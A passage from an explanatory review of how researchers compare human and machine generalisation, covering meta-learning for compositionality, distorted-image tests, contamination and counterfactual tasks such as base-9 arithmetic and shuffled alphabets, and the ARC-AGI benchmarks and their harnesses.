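The 25 participants gave exactly the right answer to 80.7% of the new instructions, and to 72.5% of those that required longer outputs than any example. In about a quarter of their errors (24.4%), they translated each word into a single circle, as if "fep" were a colour. In other errors, they kept the colours in the order of the words when "kiki" should have swapped them. Another 29 people guessed the meanings of instructions without seeing any examples, and 17 of them showed both habits and also gave every instruction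 a different answer. The habits therefore seem to be preferences that people bring to the task.

The 80.7% figure covers only attentive people who had learned the examples. Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people, excluded five who failed attention checks, and dropped 13% of the remaining responses because the participant had not reproduced all the relevant examples. The examples stayed on screen during the test, so participants did not have to remember them.

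### Practice on a stream of small grammars

A standard transformer trained only on the 14 examples got every test instruction wrong in all ten runs. But the participants had a lifetime of practice with language, while this network started from random weights. Lake and Baroni therefore gave the same type of network practice at learning new languages, a procedure they call meta-learning for compositionality.

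In each training episode, a program generates a small grammar with four colour words and three function words. The network receives a set of examples and one new instruction as a single input, and produces a row of circles. Training adjusts the weights to make the target answer more likely. The next episode has another grammar, in which "dax" may be a different colour or a function, so memorising its meaning doesn't help and the network has to learn to extract meanings from the examples. The network went through 100,000 of these episodes 50 times. For the final test, the researchers froze the weights, so the network could learn the new language only from the examples in its input.

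In the best of ten runs, the network got every test instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers instead drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, it scored 82.4%, and 77.8% on longer outputs. Like people, it sometimes translated each word into a single circle, and this mistake accounted for 56.3% of its errors.

Much of this resemblance came from the training targets. Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with one containing a human-like error in 20% of cases, a share they chose to match the participants' accuracy. The network's score of about 80% and its types of error are therefore not independent evidence that it works as people do. A symbolic model that applied the correct grammar with the same kinds of error predicted the participants' answers as well as the network did. The network's one less obvious success was that it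 tended to do worse on the instructions people found difficult (a correlation of 0.79), but there were only ten instructions.

The method also improved results on SCAN and COGS. During training, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the meanings of words within classes such as nouns or verbs. The network then got 99.8% of the withheld "jump" commands right, and 99.1% of the lexical cases in COGS. Shuffling gives the network evidence that the words in a class are interchangeable, the assumption that Gordon and colleagues built into the design of their SCAN network. Shuffling does not help with structure, and the network got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and all three structural cases in COGS.

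### Whether the test grammar was new

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argued that the network might have memorised patterns of rules and learned only to fill in the right words and colours. They found that 179 of the 200 grammars Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation had a combination of function rules that also occurred in training, if the choice of words and colours was ignored.

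That figure does not apply to the grammar used with people. Lake and Baroni had kept this grammar out of training under every possible relabelling of its words and colours, so its combination of rules was new, but the network had practised each kind of rule. The grammar was outside the support of the training distribution only because the researchers had stopped their generator from producing it. The test therefore resembles the held-out splits of SCAN, with whole rules as the familiar parts. Lake and Baroni accept this limit, writing that meta-learning alone will not let a standard network handle episodes unlike those it practised on.

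Woydt and colleagues also found erratic behaviour on the kind of grammar the network had practised. They ran the validation instructions ten times each, and in the three worst episodes the network succeeded only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst, it often treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "three times", although this contradicted one of the examples. Judging by its file name, this network was the one trained to make human-like errors, so some inconsistency was to be expected, but training on wrong targets in 20% of cases would not explain a success rate of 41%. They recommend training models to check their guesses against the examples before answering.

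Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, avoided this problem by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the grammar people had seen, generated 100 new instructions, and tested each with every assignment of colours to words. The network was always right on 51 instructions and always wrong on 25.

The network often got the instruction "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" wrong. The first three words give red, yellow, red, the last two give three yellows, and "kiki" puts the second group first. The network produced the correct answer for 46% of the colour assignments. Shuffling the order of the examples, which Lake suggested by email, raised the figure to 64%. Many of the other answers fitted a different grouping of the words, but some fitted none. Accuracy also depended on the colour of the withheld word. Before the shuffling,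 it was 62% for green and 16% for yellow, a difference that should not exist if the network treats colours as arbitrary symbols.

Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this failure with the network's success on "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which they consider almost the same problem. That problem is much easier, because the answer is six yellow circles however the network groups the words. Success on it is therefore little evidence that the network had learned the right order.

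Goodale and Mascarenhas's most informative experiment changed how many times "fep" repeats a colour. The rules in training had produced between two and eight circles, and the network failed when "fep" meant one repetition or nine. It failed even when the instruction and its answer were among the examples in its input. Length could explain the failure at nine, but not the failure at one. They then trained new networks without any rules of length four. Although these networks had practised with both shorter and longer rules, they could not reliably learn a fourfold repetition, which is a failure to interpolate in the number of repetitions.

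Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would handle the missing number easily. That seems likely, but they did not test any people, so the comparison lacks human results for the instructions where the network did worst. They also cite Lake and Baroni's finding that GPT-4 scored 58% on the original task, but that result dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to current models.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) divides Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge into two questions: whether networks can match compositional behaviour, and whether a network that does so is merely implementing a symbolic system. Comparing a network's scores with people's provides evidence on the first question but cannot settle the second, so part of the dispute would remain even if a network answered every instruction correctly. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a table listing every sentence of a tiny language, which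 would give perfect results without explaining why those sentences belong together.

### Distorted pictures

Vision researchers can show people and networks exactly the same images. Geirhos and other researchers published such a comparison in 2018, when image networks coped with distortion much worse than people did. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports a later comparison using 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Ninety people sorted the images into 16 categories such as "dog" and "chair". The researchers also tested 52 networks, and the best exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. The largest gains came from increasing the number of training images, which ranged from about one million to nearly a billion, rather than from new designs.

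Similar accuracy did not mean that people and networks failed on the same images. The 2018 study could not check this because it had shown different images to different people. Geirhos and colleagues measured agreement with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Suppose a person and a network are each right on 95% of images but never fail on the same one. They agree on 90% of the images, which looks impressive, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so $\kappa$ is slightly below zero. By this measure, networks of very different designs made similar errors to one another, but people's errors were different. More training data narrowed the gap in many cases without closing it.

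A network can also do well on a distortion because it saw that distortion during training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge collections of web images already contain blur, noise and compression faults, so the standard distortions no longer lie outside the training distribution of networks that learn from these collections. They designed six stranger distortions. One replaces the original image with a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another replaces it with bent vertical lines. The best networks matched or outperformed the best of the nineteen people tested on the new images.

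This is stronger evidence of extrapolation than the 2021 result, both because the distortions were new and because people had longer to look at each image. Geirhos and colleagues had shown each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a masking pattern, to limit the repeated processing that the brain can do and most image networks cannot. The networks had therefore overtaken people who only glimpsed the images. Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds. Their comparison still favoured the networks in one way, because many of the networks had trained directly on the categories of ImageNet, the collection that supplied the original photographs.

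### Matching the conditions

Many test conditions, including viewing time and the choice of images, can create or hide a difference between people and networks. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment by Ullman and colleagues (2016), who cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it dropped by 71 percentage points, while the drop for computer vision systems was only 14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use visual features that the systems lacked. But they had chosen the images by finding where people fail. When later researchers used a network to choose the images, recognition dropped by a fairly large amount for a network and only a small amount for people.

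It is harder to give people and networks the same instructions than the same images. In the invented-word task, people read an explanation, practised with the response screen and passed a quiz, while the network learned what to do from its training episodes. Researchers have compared people with current language models on letter-string analogies and grid puzzles, where the written instructions can be nearly identical. In Quanta Magazine's interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should adapt those that psychologists use with babies and animals.

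Researchers cannot match the prior experience of people and networks at all, a difficulty Elman raised about the infant experiments. Lake and Baroni suggest that children, like their network, may acquire systematic habits through practice, though they accept that their training procedure is not a realistic model of childhood. A fairer test of that idea would be to train the network on the kind of experience a child has, then check whether it makes human-like errors that were not in its training targets.

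## Altered versions of familiar problems

Outsiders rarely know what text a deployed language model was trained on, because its developer usually publishes few details and the collection is far too large for anyone to read. If the model scores 95% on a published test, it may have learned to solve that kind of problem, or the test problems may have been in its training data (contamination), allowing it to reproduce the answers. Lake and Baroni controlled all the training data in their invented-word task, but nobody outside the company has that control over a language model, and a popular maths problem may have been on the web for years.

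Developers can search their training text for test problems, usually by looking for long runs of identical words, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can sometimes see the probability a model assigns to each token, and an unusually high probability for a test's exact wording suggests that the model was trained on it. Neither check shows what the model would have scored without contamination, so researchers change the problems and measure how far the score drops.

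### New problems for an old test

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. It became a standard test of language models, so its problems could have entered later training data in many ways. Hugh Zhang and colleagues hired people to write about 1,200 new problems in the same style without using language models, and called the new set GSM1k. They matched the two sets on features such as the number of steps and the share of problems that people could solve.

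According to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more, as memorisation would produce. But the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation was probably only part of the cause. Repeated tuning to raise GSM8K scores may account for some of the rest.

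The new problems are about as hard as the old ones, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop in scores. But because the two sets are so closely matched, GSM1k is a weak test of extrapolation. A model that had learned only the usual patterns of school maths problems, and none of the GSM8K answers, would do equally well on both sets.

### Addition in base 9

Researchers can test whether a model has a rule that holds beyond the usual cases by changing the conditions under which the rule applies. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 kinds of task in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They wrote a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the problem and $w$ is the "world", the conditions that people normally take for granted. For addition, the usual world is base 10. Wu and colleagues kept the task and changed $w$. They reasoned that if $f_w(x)$ is about equally hard in both worlds,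 a gap in accuracy shows that the model's method is tied to the usual world.

Base 9 has no digit 9, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 36 and 47, a learner works out

$$6 + 7 = 13 = 1 \times 9 + 4, \qquad 3 + 4 + 1 = 8$$

and so writes 4, carries 1 and gets 84. The same digits in base 10 give 83. The procedure is the one from school, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten, and a model that recalls the familiar sum will be wrong.

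A model might also be wrong because it ignored the words "base 9". Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the changed condition. For arithmetic, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, 40 follows 38, so a model that answers 39 is not following the instruction.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on altered versions of familiar tasks. Besides arithmetic, these included running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and finding chords on a retuned guitar. GPT-4 usually passed checks that it understood the changed conditions, but every model did substantially worse under most of them. The models mostly still did better than chance, though their accuracy in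 arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

Added difficulty could explain part of such a gap. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A model might also convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back. If it gets each of these four operations right 95% of the time, it will solve 81% of base-9 problems, compared with 95% of ordinary ones, even though its method is correct for both bases. That gap is too small to explain a fall to nearly zero.

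The pattern across bases is harder to explain by difficulty. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 is much further from base 10 than base 11 is and needs six extra digit symbols, but programmers regularly use bases 8 and 16, so both are common in text. At least for number bases, familiarity predicted success better than closeness to base 10 did. Similarly, GPT-4's best result on retuned guitars was for drop-D, a popular alternative tuning, though for most of the less common tunings, accuracy fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one.

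Wu and colleagues also lengthened the numbers from two digits to three and four. GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. They attributed this to memorisation, since a remembered answer is no harder to produce when the calculation is longer. But a model that used the same procedure in every base could show the same pattern if it made more errors per column in the less practised bases, because they would accumulate faster as the numbers got longer.

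Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap in bases 9, 11 and 16 but did not close it, and the gains levelled off. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suggest that people would also do worse in an unfamiliar base if they had to hurry, and could get the right answers with enough time. Models that did well on the usual version of a task also tended to do better on the altered version, so the authors place reasoning and reciting on a continuum, with current models using some of each.

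### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made a smaller alteration to school maths problems. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways. Most of the 25 models scored lower on average on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For several smaller models, the score varied by more than ten points from one set of 100 problems to another. The average drop for GPT-4o, one of the best models in the test, was negligible.

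Two features of the design make the smaller drops hard to interpret. The original score is based on only 100 problems, which at 95% accuracy gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a drop of two or three points could be due to chance. The altered problems also contain systematically larger numbers than the originals, and multiplying 47 by 68 is harder than multiplying 4 by 6 whether or not the learner has seen the problem before. After accounting for this difference, roughly half of the drops that otherwise survive re-analysis are no longer statistically significant.

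The better-known result came from a second alteration, which added a clause that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190. Some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by up to 65 percentage points, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost about 17. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were converting statements into operations without understanding them.

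Subtracting the small kiwis is clearly a mistake, but many such clauses are more ambiguous. If five of the kiwis had been rotten, a careful reader might well leave them out. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their altered problems, so a 2026 re-test used a new set with clauses written by a language model. Two auditors then checked whether each clause was irrelevant. They often disagreed, and one kept 36% of the problems while the other kept 12%. On the problems that either auditor kept, the drops for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

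GPT-4o was also in the original study, where it lost about 32 points, so newer training cannot explain its better result. More likely, at least some of the drop on sets like these comes from ambiguous clauses. The re-test doesn't establish this for the original problems, which nobody outside Apple could audit. It also had so few problems left that it could have missed a small effect.

Researchers can also alter a multiple-choice test by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct choice. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) reports strong effects from this change across 16 models. A model that has only learned to associate a question with its answer can no longer find that answer on the list. However, the change also makes the question harder for someone who does reason. A person who is fairly sure of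 the capital of Australia can pick Canberra from a list, but to choose "None of the other answers" they must be confident enough to reject Sydney and Melbourne without seeing Canberra.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Testing people on an altered problem can show how much harder the alteration makes it, and such tests were central to a dispute over analogies between strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*, moving the last letter one place along the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles in the 1980s as a small-scale test of analogy, and his student Melanie Mitchell wrote a program to solve them.

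In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 many of these puzzles and other kinds of analogy. Some required more than one generalisation, such as applying a change in letters to a string of numbers. GPT-3 did better than university students on the letter strings, and matched or exceeded them on most of the other tasks. Webb and colleagues had written new problems to avoid contamination, and concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

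In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) replied that individual problems could be new while the alphabet remained extremely familiar. They put a shuffled alphabet in the prompt and asked for analogies that followed its order. If, for example, D and Q trade places, the alphabet begins A, B, C, Q, E. When *ijk* changes to *ijl*, *abc* should then change to *abq*, but a model that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer *abd*. Other versions used an invented alphabet of symbols.

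On the same problems, people did about as well with a shuffled alphabet as with the ordinary one, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell borrowed the idea of a comprehension check and asked the models which letter comes before or after another in the new alphabet. The models mostly answered correctly. The comparison with people makes the results better evidence than a drop in the models' accuracy alone, because the alteration evidently did not make the problems much harder for people.

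Shuffling the alphabet could still have made the problems harder for the models. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued that solvers must count through a shuffled alphabet to find each letter's position, and that language models of the time were known to be bad at counting. A person can keep count by running a finger along the printed list. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code that could do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

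Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check weakens the counting explanation but doesn't rule it out. The models could usually find a letter's neighbour, but an analogy may require several such steps and a comparison between them. The test with code resembles the one in which models wrote programs for the Tower of Hanoi. To write useful code, GPT-4 had to work out what kind of change the example showed, so its success is evidence that it had found the abstract relation. It is weaker evidence for the original claim, which was about what a model could do unaided.

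Lewis and Mitchell extended their tests later in 2024, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The difference between people and models was clear on simple letter strings but shrank on complicated ones, where both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet. On number puzzles laid out in a grid, only one of two alterations hurt the models much more than it hurt people. The models' weakness was therefore uneven, and the shuffled alphabets alone do not show that they had no general ability to reason by analogy.

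### Conflicting rules and disturbed steps

Computer programs allow a more exact version of Wu and colleagues' experiment, because a formal definition fixes what every symbol does. CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning …?”* (2026) describes a dataset by Aditya Thimmaiah and colleagues that redefines a small programming language in two ways. One swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, so "+" subtracts and "-" adds. The other replaces the symbols for addition, subtraction and other operations with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is rare in training text. The models received the definitions and had to predict a program's final state, the rules that apply as it runs, and the full sequence of steps.

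The second version is a useful control for the first because an unfamiliar letter, unlike a swapped "+", has no established meaning that conflicts with the new rule. A model that fails only with the swapped signs can probably follow the definitions but not override the signs' old meanings. A model that fails with both has a more general difficulty in working from stated rules.

Of the 11 models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, was consistently reliable across the three tasks, and even it failed on programs with nested loops and complicated branching. CosmicAI calls reasoning from supplied formal rules a largely unsolved problem. The failures on complicated programs are weaker than the rest of the evidence, because a nested loop also gives a model many more steps where it could make a mistake, as did the long puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used.

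Other researchers keep the problem unchanged and alter the reasoning. A model that works through a problem in writing may be checking each step, or it may be producing text that resembles a solution. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of disturbance into written solutions to maths problems and had 13 models of very different sizes finish the solutions.

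| Disturbance | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 50–60% loss in small models, much less in large ones |
| Faulty unit conversion | more than 5% loss even in mid-sized models |
| Skipped steps | about 10% loss in small models, slightly less in larger ones |
| Sycophancy (pressure to agree) | about 10% loss in small models, slightly less in larger ones |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 0–6% loss, even in the smallest models |

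The large effect of arithmetic errors suggests that small models rarely check the lines they are given, not that they lack the rules for the remaining steps. If an inserted line gives 7 × 8 as 54 and the model adds 10 to get 64, the final answer is wrong even though the model's own step was right. A student who trusted a textbook example with the same error would also get 64.

Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to recover better. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found them mostly robust to such interventions, which agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that earlier errors did not make these models perform worse. However, changes in style did affect them, and the interventions significantly affected how efficiently they reasoned. Sensitivity to style is harder to reconcile with the view that these models follow rules,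 because rewording a correct step does not change its content.

### Whether the drops last

Most of these studies used models that companies have since replaced. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) re-tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They repeated each original set-up and fitted a trend to the results by release date. Each finding's score is the fitted effect for September 30, 2026, divided by the original effect, so 1 means the effect is as strong as it was and 0 means it has disappeared.

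A finding counts as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. For example, if a change of base once lowered models' scores by 60 percentage points, the finding expires when the trend falls to 12 points, even though some models may still do much worse. By this standard, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired.

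Queen and Zou list arithmetic in other bases, the clearest case in Wu and colleagues' study, as an expired finding. They list the "reversal curse" as weakened. This is the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to fail when asked which thing is B, first found in experiments with controlled training data. Their examples of expired or weakened findings don't include GSM1k, GSM-Symbolic or the shuffled alphabets, so their verdict on base 9 doesn't necessarily apply to those. They do list failures at counting letters as expired. If Webb and colleagues were right that counting was the obstacle, current models should handle shuffled alphabets without running code, which would be a simple test of their explanation.

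The 44% comes from a selection of well-known findings, so it is not an estimate for research on language models in general, but it is still a strong reason to put a date on every claim of this kind. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 article that drew conclusions about generative AI as a whole from tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

When a finding no longer holds for current models, it is less clear what this shows about generalisation. The models may have learned a procedure for addition that works in any base. They may also have been trained on many more base-9 problems, which would make base 9 another familiar condition. Wu and colleagues published their problems and code in 2023, and developers who read about a weakness can write training examples to remove it. Even in 2023, Wu and colleagues warned that some of their changed conditions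 had probably appeared in pretraining text, so the true gap in performance between familiar and entirely new conditions might be larger.

Current models still occasionally fail when a question is changed slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of single questions correctly, but their average fell to 85.8% when the score required consistent success across repeated runs and variants.

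Independent errors could explain a gap of this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four out of four right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The results are therefore good evidence that the models are not fully reliable, but give little reason to think that a model which solves one version has merely remembered it.

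A more decisive test would use several altered problems that are equally hard for people, some long public and others written after the model's training ended. If the model did well on the public ones and badly on the new ones, it probably benefited from practice on the public ones. Equal success on both would suggest that it had learned a general rule. Researchers can also generate a new alteration for every test, or use problems that aren't based on familiar ones, as the designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles tried to do.

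## Puzzles designed to be new: the ARC-AGI tests

Researchers can write puzzles with new rules, rather than alter familiar problems, and keep the test puzzles secret. François Chollet did this in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which he intended to be easy for people and hard for machines. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since added two more versions and runs an annual contest. The best AI systems now score above 95% on all three versions, so researchers now disagree about what this success means rather than whether machines can solve the puzzles.

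### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-written rules. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His full formula uses information theory, but its core is an average, over many tasks, of

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

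Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is 0 if the shortest of the programs that do best on the training cases also solves the test cases. It approaches 1 as that program becomes less useful for writing one that solves the test cases.

Suppose two systems both have priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but the first has experience of 0.2 and the second has 1.8. The first rates five times as high. Nobody can calculate these quantities for real systems, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. A practical test can only approximate the definition by limiting the knowledge and practice that a solver can use.

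Chollet also graded generalisation by how unfamiliar the new cases are. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not need to generalise. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, such as new photographs of cats and dogs, and is close to interpolation. Broad generalisation means handling situations that the developers did not foresee within a wide category of tasks. A robot would need it to make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

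Developers can anticipate a case and prepare a system for it even if the system has never seen it. Chollet therefore wanted test cases that were new to the developers too, which is why the Foundation hides its test puzzles.

### What a puzzle looks like

Each puzzle in the first two versions has a few example pairs of coloured grids, usually three to five, and a test input. Each pair shows an input and its output. The solver has to infer the rule that turns inputs into outputs and then produce the missing output exactly. In one public puzzle, the inputs show green cells on a black background, and the outputs are the same except that every black area enclosed by green is yellow. The examples also show that green cells touching only at their corners can enclose an area, because the cell inside a diamond of four green cells turns yellow.

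The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that agents have goals. Each puzzle has its own rule, but the rules share concepts. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 is therefore mostly a test of systematic generalisation, made harder because the solver has to discover how the familiar concepts combine.

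### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

How well people do depends on who takes the test. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, but the Foundation gave no further information about them. In an independent study, 1,729 crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. About ten workers tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases.

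Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% before the Foundation's 2024 contest to 55.5% during it. Much of the gain came from test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights on the examples in each new puzzle before answering it.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the Foundation's cost limit, and 87.5% with far more computing power, at roughly $4,500 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. OpenAI had trained o3 on public ARC puzzles, so the format was not new to it, but the hidden puzzles had their own rules. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per puzzle, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models at 98.5% by November 2026.

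The Foundation reports costs because, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". But the cost of running a model does not measure its experience, which is part of Chollet's formula. A company could spend heavily to train a model on millions of similar puzzles and then run it cheaply.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the contest winners

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with harder puzzles in the same format. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and the Foundation kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's technical report, describes all the puzzles as solvable by people without prior training, but any one person may not be able to solve them all. If nine people tried a puzzle and each had a 50% chance of solving it, at least two would succeed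 98% of the time, and the puzzle would be kept.

Contest entries run offline on private puzzles, with a computing budget of 50 dollars for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. These conditions exclude the largest models, but they protect the puzzles better than tests of commercial models do, since those usually involve sending the puzzles to the developer's servers.

The 2025 winner, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, scored 24%, at what ARC Prize reported as 20 cents per puzzle. The team trained a model with 4 billion weights on synthetic puzzles and then used test-time training. Such systems usually create extra examples by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colours. Combining eight orientations with every reordering of the nine colours other than black gives up to 2.9 million versions of one pair of grids. Like Lake and Baroni's shuffling of word meanings, these variations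 give the model evidence about which features of the examples don't matter.

Others built "refinement loops" around large commercial models. The model proposes a rule, often as a program. Software then checks the rule against the puzzle's examples, and the model revises it if it fails. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq used GPT-5.2 this way to score 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The examples let the system reject a bad rule without help from a person, but real problems often provide no such check.

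The Foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25%, compared with the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Chen's score won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not explain how Chen's system combines them. The winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can remove a system's components, or its synthetic training data, and measure how much each contributed.

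Smaller systems give a clearer idea of how much prior experience the puzzles require, because researchers know much more about what these systems start with. A network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's even cheaper network, which also started from random weights, learned from the public training puzzles and the worked examples in the evaluation puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program uses hand-written detectors for core knowledge to guide its search for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. These scores are low compared with those of commercial models.

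### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the worked examples with small video games. At each step, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nothing explains what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. A player may have to discover, for example, that one shape is a key, that touching it opens a door, and that reaching the door ends the level.

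The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline from people who were also playing for the first time. A score of 100% requires finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. Players gather information by acting, so the score is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles would be. It accounts for the experience a system gains during the test, but not in training.

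When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score by a leading model was 0.51%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The Foundation then studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation traced their failures to three recurring kinds of error.

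Part of the trouble came from the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and keeps during a test, and what actions it can take. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

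When OpenAI turned on two general settings, one that keeps earlier reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with one sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the official harness had put the model at a disadvantage that had little to do with its ability to find rules.

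Zeng and colleagues changed the harness much more. Their harness, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. It reached 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 99% with two Claude models. When a game scored below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the totals. They also supplied the strategy of writing and testing a program, although the model had to work out what each program should contain.

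### GPT-6 Astra and the gap between harnesses

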